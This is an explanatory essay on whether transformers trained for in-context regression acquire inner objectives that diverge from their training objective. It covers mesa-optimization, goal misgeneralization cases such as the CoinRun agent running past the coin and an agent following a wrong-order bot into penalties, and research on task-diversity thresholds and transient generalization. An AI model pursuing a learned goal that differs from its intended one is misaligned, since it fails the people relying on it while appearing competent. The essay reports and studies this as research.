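# Does the behavior of in-context learners on unfamiliar prompts show divergent inner objectives?

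## What do in-context learners have to do with worries about inner objectives?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to solve a task from examples in its input, called the prompt, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. For example, a language model given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" can continue with "dog". Transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, are good at this. Researchers can study the ability by training small transformers only on invented mathematical problems, so that they know exactly which problems the training contained.

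AI safety researchers ask what trained networks aim at, if anything. Training selects a network because it scores well on some measure, but the network may not pursue that measure, since many aims would have produced the same scores on the same data. This concern applies to in-context learners because a network that learns from its prompt might contain a small learning algorithm with its own objective. If it does, prompts unlike the training problems are an obvious place to look for a difference between that objective and the one used in training.

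### A regression problem in the prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested in-context learning with regression, which means predicting a number from other numbers. For each prompt, they picked a hidden vector w of 20 random numbers and a series of random inputs x1, x2 and so on, also 20 numbers each. They computed each output y as w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The model receives the sequence (x1, y1, ..., xk, yk, x) and has to output w·x for the last input. Because w is new for each prompt and never appears in it, the model has to infer w from the pairs or do something equivalent. Each hidden rule is a task, and the distribution that training tasks are drawn from is the pretraining task distribution.

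During training the model makes a guess at every point of the prompt. After i pairs it sees the next input and predicts the next output, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth:

average over prompts of 1/(k+1) × Σ (prediction after i pairs − y at position i+1)², for i = 0, ..., k

The trained transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. Least squares, the standard method and the best possible one here, reaches zero error at 20 examples, because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns.

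When the examples leave w uncertain, the best guess depends on how error is measured, which here is by squared error. Suppose w is a single number that was always either 1 or 3 in training, equally often. Those starting odds are the prior. A few noisy examples then raise the probability that w = 3 to three in four, and the updated odds are the posterior. For a new input x = 2, the right answer is either 6 or 2. Answering 6 gives an average squared error of 4, because there is a one-in-four chance of missing by 4. Answering 5 gives an average of 3, the lowest possible. Five is the posterior mean, the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities after the examples.

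A model that perfectly minimized the training loss would give the posterior mean on every prompt that training can produce, with the pretraining task distribution as its prior. If the model applies the same calculation to a prompt generated with w = 10, its answer for x = 2 will stay between 2 and 6 no matter how many examples the prompt contains, although the correct answer is 20. That answer is badly wrong even though the procedure behind it is optimal for the training problems. The training loss also doesn't determine whether the model applies the same calculation to such a prompt, because the loss is averaged only over prompts that training can produce, and none of those have w = 10.

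### Optimizers that training produces

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the vocabulary for the worry about inner objectives in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap is not one, because it runs no search, even though its designer optimized it to keep water in the bottle.

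Training a neural network always involves one optimizer, the training algorithm. This is usually gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. In the regression experiment, the base objective is the average squared error over training prompts. The trained network may itself run an optimization. If so, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion its search uses is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to give good scores in training, since no programmer writes it down. Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Outer alignment is the fit between the base objective and what the programmers wanted, a separate problem that hardly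 arises in regression.

Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to the doors, or it might navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. They note in passing that it might also fail to do anything sensible.

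Why expect training to produce an optimizer at all? One of their arguments turns on the variety of the training problems, which makes it relevant to in-context learning. Say the environment has N different instances, each needing its own solution. The base optimizer has a fixed amount of optimization work P to spend. It can spend f(x) of it on building a network that does x units of work itself whenever it meets an instance, and spread the rest over the N instances. Each instance then gets

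(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while x stays fixed, so building a network that does its own optimizing becomes worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues rightly call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but in-context regression has a very large N because every prompt uses a new w. They also judged that meta-learning, the training of models that learn, was the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers, and Garg and colleagues describe their own training as meta-learning.

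### Why some researchers call in-context learning mesa-optimization

Fitting a rule to data is an optimization problem, and a transformer that predicts y well from the pairs in its prompt appears to be fitting one. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) connected this to Hubinger's term, mesa-optimization, through the hypothesis that the forward pass, the single run of computation from prompt to answer, carries out gradient descent on an error computed from the data in the prompt. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) adopted the term in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences from simple dynamical systems, and they argue that the network fits a small linear model to the sequence so far by reducing its squared error on the items already seen. Their mesa-objective is this squared error.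 The small model's parameters exist only in the network's activity while it reads the prompt, and the trained weights do not change.

Commenters on the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* disagreed about whether the 2022 work shows mesa-optimizers. One, davidad, took it as strong evidence that they are "real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, found the word "optimizer" vacuous here, because any program maximizes some function if one is free to pick a function that peaks at whatever the program does. On this view, a system should be able to adapt when someone changes its objective to count as an optimizer, and these transformers take gradient steps on only one fixed loss. The objection has some force against a loose use of the term, but less against the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, who used the example of a bottle cap to address the same problem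 and required an internal search guided by an explicit objective. Whether a few layers of curve fitting amount to such a search is less clear.

Even if this counts as a mesa-objective, it doesn't look worrying. The base objective is to predict the next output well, averaged over all training prompts, while the inner objective is to fit the examples already in the current prompt. The two are formally different, but fitting the examples well usually leads to good predictions. For inner alignment to fail, the inner procedure would have to optimize some other criterion that coincides with good prediction only on familiar prompts. One candidate is "find the known task that best matches these examples", since some known task always matches in training.

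### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration of a learned aim differing from the trained one uses the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward when it touches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior leads to reward. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still made its way competently to the right-hand end, often going straight past the coin.

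Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They distinguish it from capability failure, where the skills break down. Their talk slides show a capability failure in the same game, caused by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. They also propose a formal test that compares how probable a path through the environment is if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward and if it comes from a fixed, aimless policy. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 when it got stuck after its starting point changed.

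Two possible goals, "go right" and "go to the end wall", fit the CoinRun agent's first result, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. Coin counts are a poorer guide to an agent's goal than one might expect, because an agent running right bumps into many coins by accident. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, but greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference. One of the follow-up's agents ended up jumping against the right wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

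All of this evidence is about behavior. Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined the internal state of a CoinRun agent in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, and it seemed not to represent the coin at all. That makes "it wanted the wall and not the coin" a strange description, since the agent may never have had the coin as an option. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. So the best-known example of the failure shows a wrong behavioral objective, which is Hubinger and colleagues' term for what a system appears to optimize, but it doesn't establish what the system's mesa-objective is, or whether it has one.

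The failure also depended on a narrow training set. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the moved coin far more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the example to explain goal misgeneralization. Researchers still can't say in general which goal a given course of training will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem and compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

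### Three marks of the failure

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the idea beyond reinforcement learning, which makes it usable for a transformer that only outputs numbers. Adapted slightly from their criteria, the worry predicts three marks:

1. The model behaves well in training.
2. Its competence survives the shift to the new situation.
3. Its behavior after the shift fits one consistent aim, and that aim differs from the intended one.

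One of their experiments shows how the marks separate the two kinds of failure. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a hidden order, and in training it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It had behaved well in training, but it was no longer competent and showed no clear aim. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot expertly around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. This second case has all three marks, and the agent scored worse than it would have by doing nothing.

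Any behavior perfectly achieves the aim of producing that behavior (the bottle-cap problem), so Shah and colleagues count an aim as consistent only if the model scores near-optimally on some *non-trivial* task. For an in-context regression model, this means that its wrong answers should be close to the right answers for some other problem that one can state in advance, such as "predict as if w were one of the training vectors". Large errors alone are not enough. The formal definition also requires that the model be able to do the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning or a better prompt would get it to do so. A model that could not solve the new problem under any prompt has a capability failure, even if its answers look orderly.

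Shah and colleagues include one case that uses examples in a prompt. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. Gopher correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues interpret the misgeneralized goal as "ask at least one question before answering". The case is a slightly odd fit because the ten dialogues stand in for training and the weights never changed, but it shows that the marks of goal misgeneralization can apply to in-context learning.

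Their definition does not require a model to represent a goal internally, whereas a mesa-objective is internal by definition. A model could show every mark without running an internal search, so seeing the marks would not settle what is going on inside it. They are best read as what one should see if the inner alignment worry is right about a model.

### Three ways for a prompt to be unfamiliar

Researchers call a prompt "out-of-distribution" when it is drawn from a distribution other than the training one. In regression, the term covers at least three changes. Garg and colleagues use separate notation for the distribution of functions and the distribution of inputs.

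With *new tasks*, the inputs look as they did in training and the hidden rule is of the same kind, but the particular w is new. It matters a good deal how new it is. A w from a region never sampled in training, like the w = 10 above, is new in a much stronger sense than a fresh draw from a distribution that training sampled millions of times.

With *new inputs*, the rule can be ordinary while the x values are unfamiliar. They may be larger or bunched along a few directions, or the final x may lie far from the examples. Garg and colleagues found that the model's error after 40 examples was much higher when they tripled the inputs (0.58) than when they tripled w (0.0278), even though both changes make the outputs three times as large.

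A prompt with a *new function class* uses a different kind of rule from those in training. A function class is a family of rules, such as linear functions, linear functions that use only 3 of the 20 inputs, or decision trees. Garg and colleagues trained one transformer on prompts generated by small neural networks. When they tested it on linear functions, its error fell to 0.01 after 100 examples. This was a mild test because small networks of the type they used can represent a linear function exactly, so the new rule was in a sense already among the familiar ones. A sine wave would be a harder test for a model trained only on straight lines, because it falls outside that family.

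## How many training tasks does a model need before it can solve a new one?

The mildest way to make a prompt unfamiliar is to change only w. Garg and colleagues' transformers handled new values of w easily, but every training prompt had also used a new w, so the supply of training tasks was effectively unlimited. Most training data covers a limited number of tasks and repeats many of them. A network trained on such data could store the list of training tasks and use the examples in the prompt only to look up which one applies, instead of learning to do regression.

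Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Their transformers learned something close to a lookup over the training tasks when there were few of them, and something close to regression when there were many. The training loss alone would not predict the number of tasks at which this change occurred.

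### Training on a fixed list

Before training, they drew M vectors, each made of 8 independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and then kept these vectors fixed. Every training prompt used one of them, w, picked with equal odds, together with 16 fresh inputs x and their outputs y = w·x + noise, where the noise had variance 0.25. They used M to measure task diversity and raised it as high as 2^20, about a million.

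The main ("base") model had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step, or 128 million prompts in total. That is two million prompts per task with 64 tasks, and about 3,900 per task with 32,768. The inputs and noise were new in every prompt, so no prompt repeated and the only thing a model could usefully memorize was the list of vectors.

They then tested each model on fresh prompts from the M training tasks and on prompts from new tasks, each with a newly drawn w. These tasks are new in a fairly weak sense, since their w comes from the same Gaussian as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case of tasks from a region that training left out.

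### The best predictor for the list, and the best for the whole distribution

Regression makes a good test because the ideal answer is known in both cases. If w must be one of the M training vectors, the best estimator is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It gives every training vector w_i a weight p_i according to how well that vector fits the examples so far, and then averages:

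E_i = Σ (y_j − w_i·x_j)², summed over the examples j in the prompt

p_i = exp(−E_i / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−E_l / 2σ²), with the lower sum over all M tasks l

w_dMMSE = Σ p_i w_i

Here σ² is the noise variance. Before the first example, all the weights are equal, so the estimate is the plain average of the training vectors. As examples accumulate, the weights of vectors that fit badly shrink exponentially.

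If w can instead be any draw from the Gaussian, the best estimator is ridge regression:

w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y is the column of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula gives the vector w that minimizes the squared error on the examples plus σ² times the squared length of w. The penalty on length keeps the estimate near zero when there are few examples and matters less as more arrive. The formula doesn't use the list of training vectors.

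The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, as in the earlier example with two possible values of w. dMMSE minimizes the training loss because it gives the posterior mean at every point of every training prompt. Training picks each w_i with probability 1/M, and under Gaussian noise the probability of the observed outputs given w_i is proportional to exp(−E_i / 2σ²), so by Bayes' rule the posterior probability of w_i is p_i. The noise on the next output averages to zero, so the posterior mean of that output is w_dMMSE·x. The same argument with a Gaussian prior in place of the list gives ridge.

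So the training loss favors dMMSE over every other predictor, including ridge. Strictly speaking, this is true even for new tasks, which training never presents, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and any sequence of numbers could have come from a training task. But with a short list of training tasks, a prompt from a new task is usually so improbable under training that a real network gets almost no signal about it.

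### Two training tasks and a new one

A small example shows how dMMSE behaves on a task outside its list of training tasks. Let w be a single number, with training tasks w = +1 and w = −1 and a new task w = 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, every example has x = 1 and y = 0.2 exactly, and the estimators use a noise variance of 0.25.

After n examples, the squared errors are 0.64n for the task +1 and 1.44n for the task −1. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 and taking exponentials gives weights proportional to exp(−1.28n) and exp(−2.88n), so each example multiplies the odds in favor of +1 by e^1.6, which is about 5. The weighted average of +1 and −1 is tanh(0.8n), which rises from 0 towards 1 as n grows. Ridge gives 0.2n / (n + 0.25).

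| Examples | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate | True w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

With no examples, dMMSE is off by 0.2. After one example it is off by 0.46, and after five by 0.80. The true task has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise, so more examples only shift weight between the two listed tasks, toward +1. The +1 task fits poorly. It misses every output by 0.8 in the same direction, although the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. It still gains weight because the weights depend only on how the listed tasks compare with each other, and −1 fits worse.

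This is reversion to the pretraining prior, in which the model answers a prompt from a new task as if it came from a task seen in training. The errors are systematic because the answers are close to the correct ones for w = +1.

### What the transformers learned

Up to about 2^6 = 64 training tasks, the base model behaved like dMMSE. Its error was close to the minimum possible on the training tasks and well above ridge's on new tasks. Above 64 tasks, its error on both training and new tasks began to move from dMMSE's towards ridge's. dMMSE also moves towards ridge as tasks are added, because a very long list of Gaussian vectors resembles the Gaussian distribution. But the model got close to ridge with far fewer tasks than dMMSE needed, and it was much more accurate than dMMSE on new tasks over a wide range of M.

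With a fixed amount of training this change is gradual, so the error curves show no threshold. Raventós and colleagues found one by increasing the training data while holding M fixed. They doubled the batch size from 256 to 512 prompts, then to 1,024, and measured the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and those of each estimator. Up to 2^14 tasks (16,384), more data brought the model closer to dMMSE. From 2^15 tasks (32,768) on, more data brought it closer to ridge on both new tasks and the training tasks, even though dMMSE has the lowest training loss.

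The task-diversity threshold for the base model therefore lies between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, more than 200 times the 2^6 tasks at which the model starts to depart from dMMSE. A model trained on 2^10 tasks, which is between these two points, already does better than dMMSE on new tasks but not as well as ridge. More training on the same 2^10 tasks would make it worse on new ones.

Raventós and colleagues infer that the change would become a sharp jump if the number of prompts per task went to infinity. That is an extrapolation from a few doublings. Several variations do support the location of the threshold, though:

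- Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. When they traded steps against batch size and kept the total number of prompts constant, the resulting models behaved identically, so the amount of data seems to be what matters.
- A smaller model with 4 layers had its threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. The threshold stayed put when this model got eight times the data.
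- Drawing the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a Gaussian, left the base model's threshold between 2^14 and 2^15. Ridge isn't optimal for such tasks, so they used a transformer trained on an endless supply of them as the yardstick.

They also tested how the threshold changes with the dimension of the regression problem, using a larger, 12-layer model. They increased the number of examples with the dimension and kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. Three points are not many, but this growth is surprisingly slow for a predictor that works by finding nearby training tasks. Such a predictor would need training tasks that cover the space, and the number of vectors needed for that grows exponentially with the dimension. With 2^20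 training tasks, dMMSE's predictions on new tasks moved further from ridge as the dimension increased, while the transformer's stayed about equally close to ridge.

Raventós and colleagues also tested the transformer on tasks between two training tasks. They moved w step by step from one training vector to another, keeping its length at the average of the two vectors' lengths so that the intermediate vectors wouldn't be unusually short. The middle of such a path is usually far from every training task. With 2^5 training tasks, the transformer's error followed dMMSE's along the whole path and was well above ridge's in the middle. With 2^10, its error in the middle was lower than dMMSE's but higher than ridge's, and with 2^15 it matched ridge's.

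### Blurred memory, short training, and model size

The transformer might still be memorizing the training tasks, but imprecisely. A network that can't store 10,000 vectors exactly might store them roughly, and a rough list covers more of the space than an exact one. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a smoothed version of dMMSE, which replaces each training vector with a small Gaussian cloud. They used the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, which favored the memorization hypothesis. From 2^13 tasks on, the transformer was still more accurate than the smoothed estimator. This is good evidence against that kind of blurring, but it doesn't rule out other imprecise forms of memory, such as one that stores some of the tasks exactly and none of the others.

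Raventós and colleagues trained the small models for up to 2 million steps to check whether models above the threshold simply needed more time to memorize the list. When the list was short, the distance to ridge fell and then rose as the model turned towards dMMSE. The turning point came later for longer lists, at a time proportional to M^0.47, so four times as many tasks took roughly twice as long. This relationship held for lists of up to 2^10 tasks. For longer lists, the distance to ridge kept falling until the end of training, well past the predicted turning point.

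So the break in the rule makes it less likely that undertraining is the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a turn much later in training. As Raventós and colleagues point out, training was finite, and the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) fell to zero by the end of every run. The break also came slightly early, since the batch-size comparison puts the small model's threshold above 2^11.

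They then compared the weights of the trained networks. If averaging two networks' weights gives a network that still has a low loss, the two originals lie in the same basin of the loss landscape. If the average has a high loss, a barrier separates them. Small models trained on about 2^13 tasks or more shared a basin with models trained on an endless supply of tasks, while a high barrier separated models trained on fewer tasks from those models. Models trained on many tasks therefore seem to have found much the same solution as models that never saw a task twice, although the barrier disappeared at a somewhat higher number of tasks than the small model's threshold.

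The threshold also depends on the network and how it is trained. Weight decay is a standard technique that pulls the weights towards zero during training. As Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell steadily, but the models got worse, with predictions beyond the threshold that were further from ridge. For the small model, more layers or a wider internal representation raised the threshold, as one would expect if a larger network can memorize more tasks. For the base model, extra width made no difference. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the small model's threshold depends on its capacity while the base model is already past that point, but they varied the number of layers only in the small model.

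### A higher training loss than necessary

On the training tasks, dMMSE has a lower loss than ridge at every M, including 2^15, where the base model still ends up near ridge. Above the threshold, the transformer's training loss is higher than the minimum, and its ability to solve new tasks depends on this. A network that had fully minimized its training loss would have reproduced dMMSE and failed on the new tasks. More data moves the model even closer to ridge, which widens the gap between its training loss and the minimum.

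The sacrifice is fairly small. In the first half of a prompt, many of the 30,000 tasks on the list still fit the examples, and their weighted average is close to the ridge estimate. The list is mainly useful near the end of the prompt, when few candidates are left. But gradient descent normally exploits small advantages if it has enough steps, so it is odd that more training doesn't exploit this one. Raventós and colleagues attribute this to some form of implicit regularization, meaning a tendency of training to favor some solutions over others for reasons other than the loss. The effect of explicit weight decay is consistent with that idea but doesn't show what the implicit regularization consists of.

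With 64 training tasks, the model gets new tasks wrong while doing almost exactly what the base objective favors, whereas with 32,768 it gets them right and to that extent departs from what the base objective favors. If "misaligned" just meant "differs from the minimizer of the training loss", the useful model would be the misaligned one. Whoever trains such a model presumably wants it to solve regression problems in general, and a set of 64 tasks doesn't capture that goal. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the failure is closer to an outer alignment problem than an inner one, even though outer alignment problems seemed hardly to arise in regression.

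### A version that mathematics can solve

Raventós and colleagues measured the threshold but didn't derive it. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, set out to explain it in a model simple enough for exact formulas. Attention is the operation by which a transformer compares each item in its input with the others and mixes in information from those that match. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the step that turns the comparisons into proportions. Lu and colleagues use one layer of it and remove the parameters that they expect to be of no use. Apart from a correction term involving the squared outputs, the network's prediction for a new input x is then

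x · A s, where s = (d/ℓ) Σ y_i x_i

Here d is the dimension, ℓ is the number of examples and A is a d × d matrix of trainable weights. With inputs scaled as in their setup, s is a noisy estimate of w. Training only chooses a matrix A that improves this estimate. Finding the best A is an ordinary regression problem with about d² unknowns that existing statistical tools can handle.

To get exact results, they let everything grow at once: the dimension d, the number of examples ℓ and the number of tasks k in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts n in proportion to d². They measure memorization by the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. For ridge this gap is zero, because ridge makes no use of the list. For the trained network, in the limit of very long prompts and very many of them, the gap is

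(1 − κ) × (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) when κ < 1, and 0 when κ > 1

where κ = k/d is the number of tasks per dimension, ρ is the noise variance, and c is the ratio of n/d² to ℓ/d, held fixed in the limit. There is a sharp transition when the number of tasks equals the number of dimensions. The factor 1 − κ has a simple interpretation. With fewer tasks than dimensions, the training vectors can't span the whole space, and a fraction 1 − κ of the directions never plays a part in any training task. The network has no reason to preserve those directions, and a new w will usually have a component in them.

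With prompts of realistic length, the transition is less abrupt, and after it the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. The gap closes far more slowly for dMMSE, because the list of training tasks must grow exponentially with d before it approximates the Gaussian well. This matches what Raventós and colleagues saw when they raised the dimension.

The theory's threshold and the transformers' both grow in proportion to the dimension, but the transformers' is about 2,000 times higher. For 8 dimensions, the theory predicts a transition at 8 tasks, while the transformers had theirs at around 16,000. One reason is that the linear network memorizes very poorly. Apart from the correction term, its estimate of w is a fixed matrix applied to s, so it can't pick one stored vector out of many as dMMSE does. The most it can memorize is which directions the training vectors tend to use. The theory's transition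 is therefore where this weak kind of memorization ends, while the transformers' threshold is probably where a stronger kind ends.

Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary nonlinear transformers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, and the gap closed with slightly fewer tasks than dimensions. This may not contradict the 2,000-fold higher threshold, because the training was very different. At 80 dimensions these models reused a fixed set of 64,000 prompts, whereas the base model of Raventós and colleagues saw 128 million fresh ones. A network may need a lot of data per task before looking up a list of training tasks becomes useful.

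Their other assumptions are standard for this kind of theory. The inputs are Gaussian and spread equally in all directions, and the network trains to a perfect fit on a fixed dataset. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, backed by simulations. They note that language models usually see each piece of data only about once, so some of these results may not apply to them.

Three other papers study nearly the same one-layer network, each changing one assumption. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) had already proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that a small number of independent tasks with a Gaussian prior is enough to bring such a network close to optimal ridge regression. This makes sense because the network can hardly memorize anything.

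In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) let tasks favor some directions over others, and the favored directions can differ between training and testing. Adding training tasks doesn't always help in this setting. The error falls steadily with more tasks if the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, but it can rise with every added task if the test tasks lie along a direction that the training tasks use only weakly. The number of tasks is therefore an incomplete measure of diversity. It worked for Raventós and colleagues partly because the Gaussian they drew tasks from has the same variance in every direction.

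Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, derive the whole course of training instead of only its end point. Each combination of weights approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly the training data constrain it, and some combinations stay unconstrained when there are fewer prompts than weights. To get an exact solution, they give each task only one prompt, so the number of tasks always equals the number of prompts. Their model therefore can't reproduce the experiment that revealed the threshold, which added data while keeping the list of tasks fixed.

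### Why there is a threshold at all

None of the linear models can store a list of tasks, so they can't explain why a network that could memorize the tasks fails to. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argue that the outcome depends on how fast the network learns to memorize relative to how fast it learns to generalize, rather than on the more obvious limit of how long a list it can store. They trained a one-layer transformer on a classification problem with K items, each with a fixed random label of +1 or −1. A prompt shows 100 labeled items and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can get the answer right by memorizing all K labels, or by finding the matching item in the prompt and copying its label. It memorized when K was well below about 10,000 and copied when K was well above that.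 Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random starting point either memorized or copied, with hardly any in between.

In their theory, separate parts of the network memorize and copy, and the network adds their outputs. The attention part learns to copy at a rate proportional to c₁/N, where N is the number of items in the prompt and c₁ is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label. Early on, c₁ is about one half. As memorization improves, c₁ falls towards zero, leaving less error for copying to reduce. If memorization is complete before the network has learned to copy, it never learns to. Having more labels to memorize slows memorization, which gives the network time to learn copying first, even if it has enough capacity to store every label.

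The weak point is the assumption that the two parts are independent. This assumption is natural in this problem, where the repeated item alone is enough for one part and the labels in the prompt are enough for the other. It's less obvious that memorizing and generalizing would use separate mechanisms in regression.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training as a Bayesian choice between two predictors, without referring to the network's parts. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's prior covers the whole distribution they came from. In regression, these are dMMSE and ridge, respectively. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, since it has to contain every training task. The model's output is an average of the two predictors' outputs,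 each weighted according to its loss and complexity. More training tasks make the memorizing predictor more complex and reduce its advantage in fit, so the balance shifts towards generalizing.

With three adjustable parameters, this scheme predicted the outputs of transformers very closely, including under training conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to set the parameters. It worked for regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn, and in all three the models moved between the same two kinds of predictor. But the scheme assumes that networks prefer simple solutions and that the loss falls with the amount of data according to a power law. The first assumption is close to the implicit regularization that Raventós and colleagues suspected.

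In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for two thresholds in the number of training tasks, each with a different cause. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. The memorizing solution identifies the chain and recalls its transition probabilities, while the generalizing solution estimates them from the sequence itself.

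The lower threshold was about 94 chains. Below it, the network went straight to memorizing and never learned the general solution. Gibson and colleagues showed by intervention that learning speed affects this threshold. When they slowed only the learning of the generalizing circuit, the threshold about doubled. When they sped up memorization by feeding the chain's identity into the network, it rose tenfold. The first result is hard to explain by loss and complexity alone, because the intervention didn't change the network's architecture or forward computation. Both solutions were still available, with the same loss and complexity as before.

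The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, is the closer match to the one that Raventós and colleagues measured. Between the lower and upper thresholds, the network learns the general solution first and memorizes the chains later. Above the upper threshold, it should keep the general solution however long it trains. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how fast the time to memorization grew as K increased. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorized, was about 5,000.

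The evidence favors storage as the explanation for this second threshold. In a network with only the memorizing mechanism, the limit depended mainly on the block that turns a stored chain into a prediction, and removing one hidden layer from that block cut the limit by a factor of ten. If regression works the same way, extra depth might affect the base model of Raventós and colleagues even though extra width didn't.

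## Why do some models generalize first and memorize later?

With an intermediate number of chains, Gibson and colleagues saw a general solution that later gave way to memorization. Researchers call this transience. The error on new tasks falls early in training and then rises again, while the error on the training tasks keeps falling. The training objective stays the same, so a model can get worse at unfamiliar prompts just because it trained for longer on the same tasks.

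### The first reports

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on classification data designed so that a model could find the right label either by copying it from a matching example in the prompt or by recalling the item's label from training. Only copying works when the prompt gives items labels they didn't have in training. The transformers first learned to copy, then gradually switched to recall. The training loss fell the whole time, so the loss curve didn't reveal the switch.

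Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning emerge and then fade across a range of model sizes and datasets. Earlier work had mostly assumed that it persists once it emerges. The finding matters to developers who want small models that are cheap to run, because they often train them for much longer than usual.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, found transient generalization in the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. They trained transformers for 500,000 steps on lists of 2 to 2^20 tasks. With up to 8 tasks, the models never learned to handle new ones, and with 16 to 64 they learned to do so only partly. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the error on new tasks fell until it matched that of ridge regression and then rose. By the end of training, this error was between those of ridge regression and dMMSE, the predictor that averages over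 the listed tasks. With 4,096 or more tasks, the error on new tasks fell and stayed low.

Panwar and colleagues call the later rise forgetting. It occurred with exactly those lists whose finished models matched neither ridge nor dMMSE. So a model that ends up between the two predictors may still have been moving from ridge to dMMSE when training stopped, rather than having settled on a compromise. That would also explain why training the base model of Raventós and colleagues longer on 2^10 tasks makes it worse on new ones.

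### Following the predictions through training

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked models' predictions, because an error curve shows that a model got worse at new tasks but not what it does instead. They trained a 2-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights at 24 levels of task diversity, ranging from a single task (M = 1) through 2^15 tasks to an unlimited supply. Every run started from the same random weights and lasted 150,000 steps. Each larger finite set of tasks contained all the smaller ones, so every finite set included the same first task, which they could use to compare the models.

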